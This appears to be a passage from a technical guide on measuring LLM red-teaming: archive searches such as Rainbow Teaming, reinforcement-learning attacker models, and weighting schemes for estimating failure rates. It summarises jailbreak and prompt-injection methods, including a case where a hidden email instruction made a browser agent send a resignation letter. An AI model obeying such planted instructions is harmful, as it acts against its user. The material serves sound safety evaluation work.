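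Most of these searches build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, using problems such as robot design. The tester first chooses *descriptors*, the features that make two attacks count as different. If the company chooses harm category and technique, its archive is a grid of 10 × 12 = 120 cells. The program runs some starting attacks, stores the best one in each cell, and then repeats four steps:

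1. Pick a stored attack at random.
2. Change it, or combine it with another stored attack.
3. Run the new attack, score the result, and classify the attack to find its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the attack already there. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose the archive holds a role-play request for help with fraud. The program rewrites it as a fictional story about stealing personal data, and the judge scores the assistant's reply 0.4 out of 1. The cell for privacy and fictional framing is empty, so the program stores the new attack there. A later attack that scores 0.7 in that cell replaces it, even if attacks in other cells score 0.9. Weak attacks are worth keeping because a small change to one may produce a strong attack in a different cell.

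Two numbers usually summarise the archive:

archive coverage = cells that hold an attack / all cells

QD-Score = sum of the best scores in those cells.

Neither number necessarily reflects real failures, because MAP-Elites stores the first attack to reach a cell however badly it performs. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show this in *Manifold of Failure*, using a 625-cell grid that sorts prompts by how indirect the request is and how much authority the user claims. They ran 15,000 queries against each target and counted a response as harmful if it scored above 0.5.

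| Target | Cells with any attack | Cells with a harmful response | QD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 213.2 |

GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and a higher QD-Score than GPT-OSS-20B, although the search never got a harmful response from it. Its QD-Score came from adding up hundreds of middling scores. Coverage can also mislead in comparisons of search methods. On GPT-OSS-20B, a method that keeps rewording its prompts reached 63% of the cells but found harmful responses in only 73 of them, half as many as MAP-Elites found.

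*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) reports two kinds of coverage. A cell is *visited* once the search has tried an attack in it. For a safety test, a cell should count as *filled* only when it holds a successful attack. The share of visited cells, like t-way coverage, measures effort, while the share of filled cells also depends on how the target responded.

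### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to jailbreaks, using a grid that crossed ten risk categories with ten attack styles. The program chose a cell before generating each new attack, favouring cells with low scores, rather than classifying the attack afterwards. A language model then rewrote a stored attack to fit the chosen cell. A second language model compared the target's response to the new attack with its response to the attack already in that cell, and the program kept the attack that produced the more harmful response.

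After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored prompts successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small models even at the time. The archive keeps one prompt per cell, so 92% means that about 92 of the 100 cells held a successful prompt, not that 92% of attempts worked. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page from the French research laboratory LORIA, lists Meta's search for adversarial prompts against Llama 3 among the uses of MAP-Elites.

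The search took many queries. Each round handled a batch of 16 to 32 prompts, and a filter dropped about a quarter of them for being too similar to the attack they came from. That leaves roughly 24,000 to 49,000 queries to the target, or at least 240 per cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran two simpler searches against Llama 2. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other varied attacks only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full method, which supports the idea that attacks from one cell help fill others.

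Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much less varied, with a measure of shared wording rising from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so without the filter the search could put nearly the same prompt in many cells. A tester who counted only filled cells would have preferred the more repetitive archive.

### Other definitions of "different"

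Later studies changed what the archive stores or how it separates attacks. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) kept every sufficiently successful prompt in a cell instead of only the best. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained four models to write attacks, each responsible for some of the attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) searched over strategies instead of wording and used fixed templates to turn each strategy into a prompt. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaced the grid with groups that form from similar prompts.

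| Study | What counts as different | Budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Risk category and attack style, with many prompts per cell | 1,000 rounds of up to 20 new prompts | Rainbow Teaming, on four models and six sets of starting prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 risk categories × 11 attack styles | 5,000 training steps, with equal evaluations for all trained attackers | Two other training methods, Rainbow Teaming and one of its successors |
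| Mitra | 6 strategies × 6 encodings × 6 prompt lengths | About 900 queries for most targets | Four target models, but no other search method |
| Shelar and Desell | Groups of prompts with similar meaning | 2,000 queries per run, ten runs per method | Four ways of forming groups, and a search without groups |

Dang and colleagues report 10,418 unique prompts against one model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming, mostly because Rainbow Teaming can store only one prompt per cell. A better comparison uses only the best prompt from each cell. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best prompts from Dang and colleagues' method succeeded 82–90% of the time, depending on the starting prompts, compared with 36–47% for Rainbow Teaming. Both methods ran for 1,000 rounds, but they may have made different numbers of queries.

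Wang and colleagues' trained attackers reached 96–98% of the cells on three models, while Rainbow Teaming reached 40–66%. The start was again unequal, because Rainbow Teaming worked from raw benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers first learned from prompts that another attack method had already improved. Their advantage over the next-best training method is more convincing, because that method reached 74–80% with the same start and the same number of evaluations.

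Mitra's archive reached only 36 of 216 cells, and 36 is also the number of strategy–encoding pairs. If each pair always produces prompts of about the same length, the other 180 cells were impossible to reach. An archive search is also unnecessary with so few pairs, since a tester with 900 queries could run each one 25 times. Mouret and Clune say more generally that exhaustive search is enough if a tester can step through the combinations of descriptors directly.

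Without a grid, the groups depend on how similarity is defined. Shelar and Desell tried two definitions. One compared lists of numbers representing the prompts' meanings, and the other used a model to predict whether two prompts implied each other. They combined each definition with two grouping rules. Under the first rule, a prompt joins a group if it is close to the group's best member. Under the second, prompts can be linked in a chain, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are grouped together even if A and C have little in common.

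On a test set of 3,139 prompts, chains based on implied meaning put 81% of the grouped prompts with others on a different topic, compared with 1.7% for chains based on numerical similarity. In the live searches, grouping by implied meaning typically produced two groups and grouping by numerical similarity produced 55. The 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 under both rules, compared with 0.60 for a search without groups. Results varied too much between runs to show which grouping rule finds stronger attacks.

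Having more groups also didn't reliably make the attacks more varied, and the best prompts became more alike over time under every method. The methods differed most clearly in the topics they covered. Among the highest-scoring results, the method using numerical similarity with chains produced 21 groups on 20 topics. The method using implied meaning with chains left 70 high-scoring prompts outside any group, 34 of which descended from one hacking request.

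### Two hundred trials over 120 cells

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. The company has 200 trials for 120 cells, so if it spreads them as evenly as possible, 80 cells get two trials and 40 get one.

Suppose attacks in a certain cell succeed 10% of the time. The chance that two independent attempts both fail is

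0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

so the cell will probably stay empty. If every cell in the grid had this weakness, the company would expect to fill only about 19 of the 120. A reader who took the other 101 for safe would be wrong about all of them.

Two failures barely change what the company should believe about a cell. If it initially thinks a cell is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 10% success rate, two failures lower the probability of the weakness from 50% to 45%. By the formula for clean results, the 95% upper limit on the cell's success rate is still 78%. To have a 90% chance of filling a cell with a 10% success rate, the company needs 22 attempts, or 2,640 for the whole grid.

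An archive search could do better than these figures if it finds a strong attack early and adapts it to other cells. But visiting each cell once would use most of the 200 trials, leaving 80 for improvements. The search also tends to try some cells more than others, so the company should publish the number of trials in each cell next to the result. A cell can be empty because the target resisted many attacks, because the search tried only one attack there, or because no attack can have that combination of features.

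Larger cells would help. If the company merges its categories and techniques into 20 cells, each gets ten trials, and a cell with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of being filled. Mouret and Clune also describe a version that starts with large cells and divides them as the search proceeds. The drawback of large cells is that one success fills a cell even if most of the attacks in it would fail.

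Adding descriptors has the opposite effect, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016). Adding the company's eight languages as a descriptor would make 960 cells, nearly five for every trial.

### What a full archive leaves out

The share of filled cells is a poor estimate of the failure rate, and the direction of the error depends on the budget. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed in every cell. Two hundred trials would fill about two of the 120 cells, which makes the assistant look safe almost everywhere. With 240 random attempts per cell, as in the smallest estimate for Rainbow Teaming, the same assistant would have 91% of its cells filled, although its average failure rate is still 1%.

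As with Success@K, more attempts produce more false alarms from the judge, so the company should rerun each stored attack and have someone read the reply before counting the cell as filled.

Every cell also counts equally toward coverage, however often real attackers use it. Suppose 90% of real attacks fall into 12 of the 120 cells. A search that fills only those 12 gets 10% coverage, while one that fills only the other 108 gets 90%, even though the first has found the weaknesses that matter most in practice.

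The programs that score and classify attacks also affect the results. Samvelyan and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts on 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. One classifier counted 66 successful prompts across 41 behaviours, while another counted eight across seven. In their hacking tests, an automatic judge marked every cell as filled, but human experts confirmed only 80–94% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues checked their style labels by having a second model relabel the attacks. Their method's QD-Score fell by 2–10% but stayed higher than those of the other trained attackers. They add that a different list of styles would also change the scores.

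Attacks with different labels may still be similar. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies the archive method to agents that use tools, describes coverage as an incomplete measure of diversity, so it also compares the 64 stored attacks by wording, meaning and the actions they cause. Agents may also carry out an attack only partly, and such attacks made up the overwhelming majority of one rival method's archive.

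A high share of covered cells also doesn't rule out a severe weakness in the rest. Shihab and Afrin simulated a 576-cell grid in which they knew how serious the worst failure in each cell was. They then treated every cell the search had reached as perfectly repaired. After 200 evaluations, the search had covered 29% of the grid, and the worst failure remained. After 2,000, it had covered 96%, but the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the original worst. They prove that no formula based on the covered share alone can guarantee a smaller worst case, because a single uncovered cell may be the most dangerous. In a real test, even a covered cell may contain a worse attack than the one the search found.

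The result doesn't record features that aren't in the grid. If one technique works on the company's assistant only in two languages other than English, a search in English will leave that technique's ten cells empty. A search that mixes languages may fill some of them, but the grid won't show that language was the cause.

### Diagnosis, training data and seeds

An archive is most useful for deciding what to investigate next. If the company fills nine of the ten cells for one technique and few others, it should look for a weakness in how the assistant handles that technique. If the filled cells instead share a harm category, the assistant may need better training on that subject. Repeating each stored attack a few times and trying some variations would show whether the pattern is real.

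The stored attacks can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks against Llama 2 7B and trained the model to refuse the attacks in 12 of them. The success rate of attacks in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive succeeded. The test on the three held-out archives greatly overstated the improvement because those attacks came from searches against the old model.

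It is less clear that training needs a varied archive. Shihab and Afrin retrained a *process reward model*, which scores each step of another model's reasoning, on attacks that had fooled it. The share of attacks that worked fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. They attribute the improvement to training on attacks in general, not to the archive's diversity.

Finally, an archive can supply starting attacks for later tests, especially if the attacks were developed against a model that is hard to break. With four responses allowed per prompt, the attacks Rainbow Teaming developed against Llama 3 8B succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral 7B and 66% on GPT-4o. Those developed against Mistral succeeded 10% of the time on Llama 3 and 1% on Llama 2. The company could therefore run the large search on a robust open model and use its 200 trials to test and adapt the resulting attacks on its own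 assistant.

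## Training a model to attack

*Reinforcement learning* changes the model that writes the attacks, whereas an archive search changes only the prompts. After each batch of attempts, a program adjusts the attacker model's weights so that it is more likely to write the kinds of attacks that worked. Once trained, the model can write attacks for new goals without a new search.

Perez and colleagues set out the basic method in 2022, pairing an attacker model with a classifier that scored the target's replies. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the loop in four steps:

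1. The attacker writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. This number is the *reward*.
4. The program adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts with high rewards more likely.

Many systems also penalise the attacker for drifting too far from the model it started as, which keeps its prompts readable. With this penalty, a perfectly trained attacker writes prompt x with a probability proportional to

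p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where p_ref(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x, r(x) is the expected reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Yun and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the starting model is equally likely to write two prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the trained attacker writes the better one e^4, or about 55, times as often.

### Mode collapse and its remedies

An attacker that finds one successful pattern tends to repeat it, which researchers call *mode collapse*. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained several attackers against a small open model, had each write 1,024 prompts, and grouped the successful ones by meaning. The attacker trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, succeeded 91.7% of the time but produced only about three distinct attacks. If the company drew its 200 trials from this attacker, it would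 see about 183 successes but learn of only about three weaknesses.

One remedy, curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong and colleagues, 2024), gives the attacker extra reward for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, adding this reward to PPO lowered its success rate to 36.8% and still produced only about four distinct attacks. An attacker can also earn the extra reward by rewording an earlier prompt. All six example prompts that Yun and colleagues print from an attacker rewarded for novelty concern weaknesses in computer networks.

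Training with a novelty reward was also unreliable. Yun and colleagues trained three attackers this way against Gemma 3 4B, and the average and spread they report imply that two succeeded almost every time and one almost never. A company that trained only one attacker could have gotten the one that almost never succeeded and concluded that Gemma was safe.

A second remedy uses a generative flow network, or *GFlowNet*, to train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied this method to red teaming. If three possible prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the attacker should write them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time, whereas an attacker that only maximises reward would always write the first.

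To turn rewards into probabilities, the program has to divide by their sum over all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, and a poor estimate of it makes training unstable. Kwon and colleagues avoid it by comparing prompts in pairs. If π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x and R(x) is the reward, training minimises

[log(π(x1) / π(x2)) − log(R(x1) / R(x2))]².

The sum cancels because it is the denominator of both probabilities. The full method found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 18 for the earlier GFlowNet, and both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. Comparing pairs explains only part of the gain. In a separate breakdown, replacing the earlier method's readability penalty with a gibberish filter raised its count from 14 to 67. Comparing pairs then raised the count to 108, and ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards raised it to 121.

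*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared the two remedies while testing its own method. Replies to the curiosity-driven attacker had an average toxicity score of 0.158, compared with 0.568 for replies to the GFlowNet attacker. The two attackers repeated their own wording to a similar degree.

The tester can also choose a varied set of attack goals before training starts. OpenAI researchers did this in 2024 by having a language model generate the goals, then training an attacker to pursue whichever one it was given. Such an attacker can't default to the easiest goal, though it may use the same technique for all of them.

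### Attacking a hardened target

Yun and colleagues change the target instead. Every 1,000 training steps, their program trains the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far and resets the attacker to its starting weights. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find others. The examples they print from this method, run with five such periods, fall into six of the classifier's 11 harm categories, while the examples from each rival method all fall into one.

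Testers can also use this kind of hardening to check what an attacker missed, by training the target to refuse that attacker's prompts and then attacking it with a different attacker. Yun and colleagues did this with four open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rates. REINFORCE is a simple training method that only maximises reward.

| Target hardened against | REINFORCE | Novelty reward | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
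|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trained attacker | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| REINFORCE | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
| Novelty reward | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| GFlowNet | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If a developer hardened a model against REINFORCE and retested it with REINFORCE, the attack success rate would be zero, but 55% of the prompts from Active Attacks would still work. An attack method's success rate on the original models poorly predicted what it would miss. The plain GFlowNet had the highest success rate on the original models, but hardening against it left many more weaknesses than hardening against Active Attacks did.

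The paper's abstract reports a gain of more than 400 times over the GFlowNet. That figure is 31.28% divided by 0.07%, the two methods' cross-attack success rates on a single model. The ratio is unstable because its denominator is so close to zero, and the 31.28% had a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs. The table's average of 28.1% across four models is better evidence, since the rate was between 24% and 31% on each.

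Kwon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Their attacker succeeded 22.5% of the time on a model hardened against the earlier GFlowNet attacker, while the GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.03% of the time on a model hardened against theirs. In both studies, the researchers designed the more successful attacker themselves.

The second attacker's successes show only some of what the first one missed, because weaknesses that neither looks for stay hidden. Yun and colleagues limited prompts to 20 tokens, so no attacker in the table could have found a weakness that needs a longer prompt. The lesson for the company is to fix the failures one attacker finds and then retest with a different one.

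### Coverage, diversity and realistic prompts

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from written policies that define 14 categories of harm, rather than a list of harmful requests. An attacker model reads one policy and writes thousands of prompts in a single pass. The target answers each prompt five times, and a prompt counts as successful only if the judge marks all five replies as harmful.

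The attacker works without training, but Hu and colleagues also trained it on pairs of prompts, teaching it to prefer a successful prompt to one that had mostly failed. This is simpler than the loop above because the program learns from a stored batch of results and doesn't query the target during training. They measured three qualities besides the success rate:

- *Coverage* is the number of harm categories in which more than 10% of the prompts succeed, not counting near-duplicates.
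- *Diversity* is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category.
- *Fidelity* measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. A small language model trained on real users' prompts estimates how predictable each text is, and a score of 1 means that the attacks are as predictable as real prompts.

The table shows the results on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attacker | Coverage | Success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
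|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes, with extra training for fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained on varied successes, with extra training for fidelity | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the success rate but made the prompts less varied and less like those of real users. The attacker in the last row beat the untrained one on every measure but wasn't the best on any of them. The company should therefore choose training data to suit its purpose. Coverage matters most if it wants to find different kinds of harm, and diversity matters most if it wants examples to train the assistant on.

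Fidelity matters for predicting failures in use, but even with a high fidelity score, the success rate doesn't predict how often the model will fail. The real prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ordinary users, so the score measures resemblance to their prompts rather than to those of real attackers.

Hu and colleagues then hardened a target twice and trained the attacker again after each round. The trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the untrained attacker's fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. A company that tested only with the untrained attacker would have missed most of the remaining weakness.

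### Counting the training queries

Counting only the prompts in the final test understates how many a trained attacker needs, because training uses prompts too. Yun and colleagues trained theirs for 5,000 steps in batches of 128, which could mean up to 640,000 prompts, or 3,200 times the company's budget. At a cent each, those prompts would cost $6,400. Kwon and colleagues' settings imply about 25,600 new prompts. Even the short attack strings in *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of prompt injection, took up to 260 queries each to train.

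Suppose training takes 10,000 queries, after which the attacker succeeds 20% of the time, while random attacks from a library succeed 2% of the time. After n further trials, the trained attacker has 0.2n successes. Random attacks, given the same total number of queries, have 0.02 × (10,000 + n). Training therefore yields more successes only if the company uses the attacker for more than about 1,111 trials, for example on several versions of its assistant. With 200 trials after training, the attacker would find 40 successes and the random attacks 204.

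Jailbreak-Zero's best-known results also depend on queries that the final test doesn't include. The untrained version succeeded on 99.5% of 200 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting a goal as a success if any of 30 prompts worked (Success@30). To choose those 30 prompts for each goal, it wrote 1,000 and collected a total of ten replies to each from two smaller models. That is 10,000 replies per goal, or two million in all, before the first query to the real target. The same method succeeded on 14.0% of goals against GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and 70.5% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

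Hu and colleagues also compared their method with PAIR, which rewrites one prompt repeatedly, allowing both methods the same number of calls to the attacker model. Against GPT-4o, their method succeeded on 98.0% of goals and PAIR on 56.5%. The comparison leaves out some of the computation used to choose the 30 prompts, because replies from the smaller models don't count as attacker calls.

### When a stand-in works

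The company could train its attacker on a cheaper model. If each query to that model costs a hundredth as much as a query to the real assistant, the 10,000 training queries cost the same as 100 queries to the assistant. An attacker that still succeeds 20% of the time on the real assistant overtakes the library after 11 trials, but if its success rate falls to 3%, it takes 200 trials.

An attacker trained against one model can do much worse against others. Kwon and colleagues' attacker succeeded 93% of the time on the model it trained on, but about 15% of the time on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Hu and colleagues had better results with individual prompts. They took prompts that had worked five times out of five on one open model, and 61–89% of these also worked on another. Keeping only the most reliable prompts probably raised that rate.

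For the strongest targets, a stand-in may be the only way to begin. Many training programs compare a group of K attempts at the same goal and learn nothing if all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group is useful is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

An attacker that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but an attacker that succeeds on 0.1% has only a 1% chance. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this the cold-start problem. They trained a small attacker to write prompt injections against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and measured Success@10 on 560 test cases.

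| Models the attacker trained on, in order | Success@10 on Luna | Success@10 on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target itself | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was too easy a stand-in. The attacks that worked on it almost never worked on Luna, so the attacker had too few successes there to learn from. Yin and colleagues therefore run the current attacker on the next model before each stage, without further training, and continue only if at least one attack succeeds. The company could use its 200 trials for this check. If the true success rate is 1%, the company has an 87% chance of seeing at least one success.

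The finished attacker also worked on models it had never trained on. Its Success@10 was 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna and 35.5% on Muse-Spark-1.2. Further training on Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its Success@10 there to 82.3%.

### OpenAI's attacker for a browser agent

A developer can train an attacker directly against its own product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack.

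In one example, the attacker put an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

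The post shows that the method finds real faults, but it gives no success rates or query counts, so readers can't tell how much safer the new version is. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over those built by outsiders, who can't see the agent's reasoning. Yin and colleagues mention a later OpenAI attacker, GPT-Red, which learned by playing against another model. OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training.

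### How the attacker shapes the estimate

A trained attacker's success rate is an average over the prompts it has learned to write. As with fuzzing, a high rate usually overstates how often ordinary attacks would work, and a low rate can make the target look much more robust than it is. The attackers that Yin and colleagues trained only on Terra failed in all 560 cases, but a better-trained attacker succeeded in 45% of them.

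The training tasks matter too. The successful attacker trained only on tasks from the software site GitHub. Its Success@10 on Terra was 58.3% for GitHub tasks but 31.7% for shopping tasks, although shopping may also be harder to attack. *PISmith* kept the target fixed and expanded the training set from 100 examples of one kind to 300 of three kinds. The average one-shot success rate rose from 87% to 99%, so the lower rate was partly a result of narrow training.

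Finally, the attacker learns to produce whatever its judge rewards, including what the judge rewards by mistake. Yun and colleagues print several attacks to show variety, and one that was counted as a success is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus. Their classifier labelled it as specialised advice. When Kwon and colleagues scored their attacks with a different classifier, the success rate stayed at about 93% but the number of distinct attacks fell from 134 to 107. Hu and colleagues had people review 140 prompts that their judge had counted as successful, and the reviewers found at least one harmful reply for 118 of them (84%).

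## Estimating a failure rate from attacks that were not drawn at random

Testers looking for failures run more trials where the target seems weak. The raw attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed in use, but testers can sometimes correct it.

Suppose the company declares the distribution of attacks that its failure rate should describe. Plain attacks make up 90% of it and succeed 0.5% of the time. Elaborate attacks make up the other 10% and succeed 20% of the time. The true rate is

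0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%.

The tester spends 150 of the 200 trials on elaborate attacks and 50 on plain ones. About 30 trials succeed, nearly all of them elaborate, so the raw ASR is 15%, six times the true rate. Weighting each group's success rate by that group's share of the declared distribution, as in stratified sampling from a table, gives an estimate that averages 2.45%.

A single test can still mislead, because there is a 78% chance that none of the 50 plain attacks succeeds. The weighted estimate is then about 2.0%, and the usual standard error is calculated as if plain attacks never succeed. But 50 attempts without a success only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate of plain attacks is below 5.8%. At a weight of 90%, a rate that high could add 5.2 points to the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group in which no attack succeeded.

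### Dividing the trials between groups

The most precise split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of trials proportional to

share of the distribution × standard deviation of results within the group.

*TS-Neyman* (2026), which develops an adaptive version of this rule, notes that it minimises the variance of the weighted estimate for a fixed budget. For a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.07 for the plain attacks and 0.4 for the elaborate ones. Multiplying these by the groups' weights gives 0.063 and 0.040, so the plain attacks should get 123 of the 200 trials.

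| Plain attacks | Elaborate attacks | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 0.96 points |
| 180 | 20 | 1.01 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.75 points |
| 123 | 77 | 0.73 points |

A simple random sample of 200 attacks would give a standard error of 1.09 points, so even the lopsided test is slightly more precise once the tester weights the results.

The tester doesn't know the success rates in advance, so they have to estimate the best split from a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which is about auditing model outputs, uses a pilot of ten per group and estimates each group's rate as (count + ½) / (10 + 1). The added half matters when attacks rarely succeed. There is a 95% chance that all ten plain attacks in the pilot fail, and without the adjustment their estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so all the remaining trials would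 go to the elaborate attacks.

But the adjustment can overshoot. If no plain attacks and two elaborate ones succeed in the pilot, the plain attacks get 147 of the remaining 180 trials. The final split of 157 to 43 has a standard error of 0.79 points, slightly higher than with an equal split. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than a balanced one. With only 200 trials and two groups, the company could reasonably skip the pilot and divide the trials equally.

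### Weighting individual attacks

*Importance sampling* extends the same correction to tests in which every attack has its own chance of selection. If p_i is attack i's share of the declared distribution, q_i is the chance that the tester selects it on a given trial, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over the n trials of (p_i / q_i) × y_i.

Suppose the tester picks a plain attack with probability 25% and an elaborate one with probability 75%. Each plain success then has a weight of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and each elaborate success has a weight of 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133. The tester expects 30 elaborate successes, which add 4.0, and 0.25 plain successes, which add 0.9. Dividing the total of 4.9 by the 200 attacks gives 2.45% again.

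The tester has to know q_i, and it must be above zero for every attack in the declared distribution. If the tester had no chance of selecting attacks that make up 5% of the distribution, no weighting can recover the results of those attacks. The true rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the estimate for the rest.

Very small chances of selection cause a different problem, which is that the estimate can be right on average but wrong in nearly every test. For example, an attack might always succeed and make up 1% of the distribution, while the tester selects it only 0.01% of the time, giving it a weight of 100. In 98% of tests with 200 trials, the attack never runs, and the estimate is one percentage point too low. In the other 2%, it runs, and a single success adds 50 percentage points.

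The tester can limit the weights by drawing some of the trials at random from the declared distribution. If each trial has a 20% chance of being drawn this way, q_i is at least a fifth of p_i, so no weight exceeds 5.

Researchers on *active testing* use such weights to choose which examples to label when evaluating a model. *Active Testing* (2021) lets earlier results influence the choice, as long as a program makes the final selection at random with known probabilities. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the weighted estimate and the average of a uniform random sample are both unbiased, so active testing helps only if the selection rule reduces the variance, and a poor rule can increase it. The company could check its rule by running the whole library on a cheap open model and comparing the estimate with the true average. *Active Testing of Large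 Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) evaluates methods this way, using 100 labelled examples.

### Which strategies allow a correction

| How the tester chose the attacks | Can weights recover the declared rate? |
|---|---|
| Random draws within groups | Yes, if every group gets some trials |
| Thompson sampling or ε-greedy | Yes, if the tester logged each attack's chance of selection and kept it above zero |
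| UCB, or a queue sorted by past success | No, because the rule leaves only one possible next attack |
| Fuzzing, tree search or an archive | Rarely, because nobody can calculate the chance of reaching a given prompt |
| A hand-picked or published table | No, because the attacks had no known chance of selection |

ε-greedy shows how little randomness a correction needs. With ten attack styles and a random choice on 10% of trials, every style keeps at least a 1% chance of selection. If the styles are equally common in the declared distribution, no weight exceeds 10. The weights also remove the bias that adaptive policies introduce into plain averages.

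A trained attacker model's probability of writing each prompt is known, so the tester could in principle reweight the results to estimate the failure rate on prompts from the starting model, before it was trained to attack. But under the training formula given earlier, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a prompt with a reward of 0 would have about 22,000 times the weight of a prompt with a reward of 1. A few unsuccessful attacks would hold almost all the weight, so 200 trials would give a useless estimate. The starting model's prompts also may not resemble those of real attackers.

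### Rare harmful replies

Importance sampling is most valuable when failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always output its most likely next word. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase could come from the judge's false positives, which add up over so many replies.

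Drawing 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

If the original model writes a certain reply once in a million times and the unsafe version writes it once in a thousand, that reply gets a weight of 0.001. To avoid extreme weights, the group blended the two models or had the unsafe version write only the first few words. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest failures.

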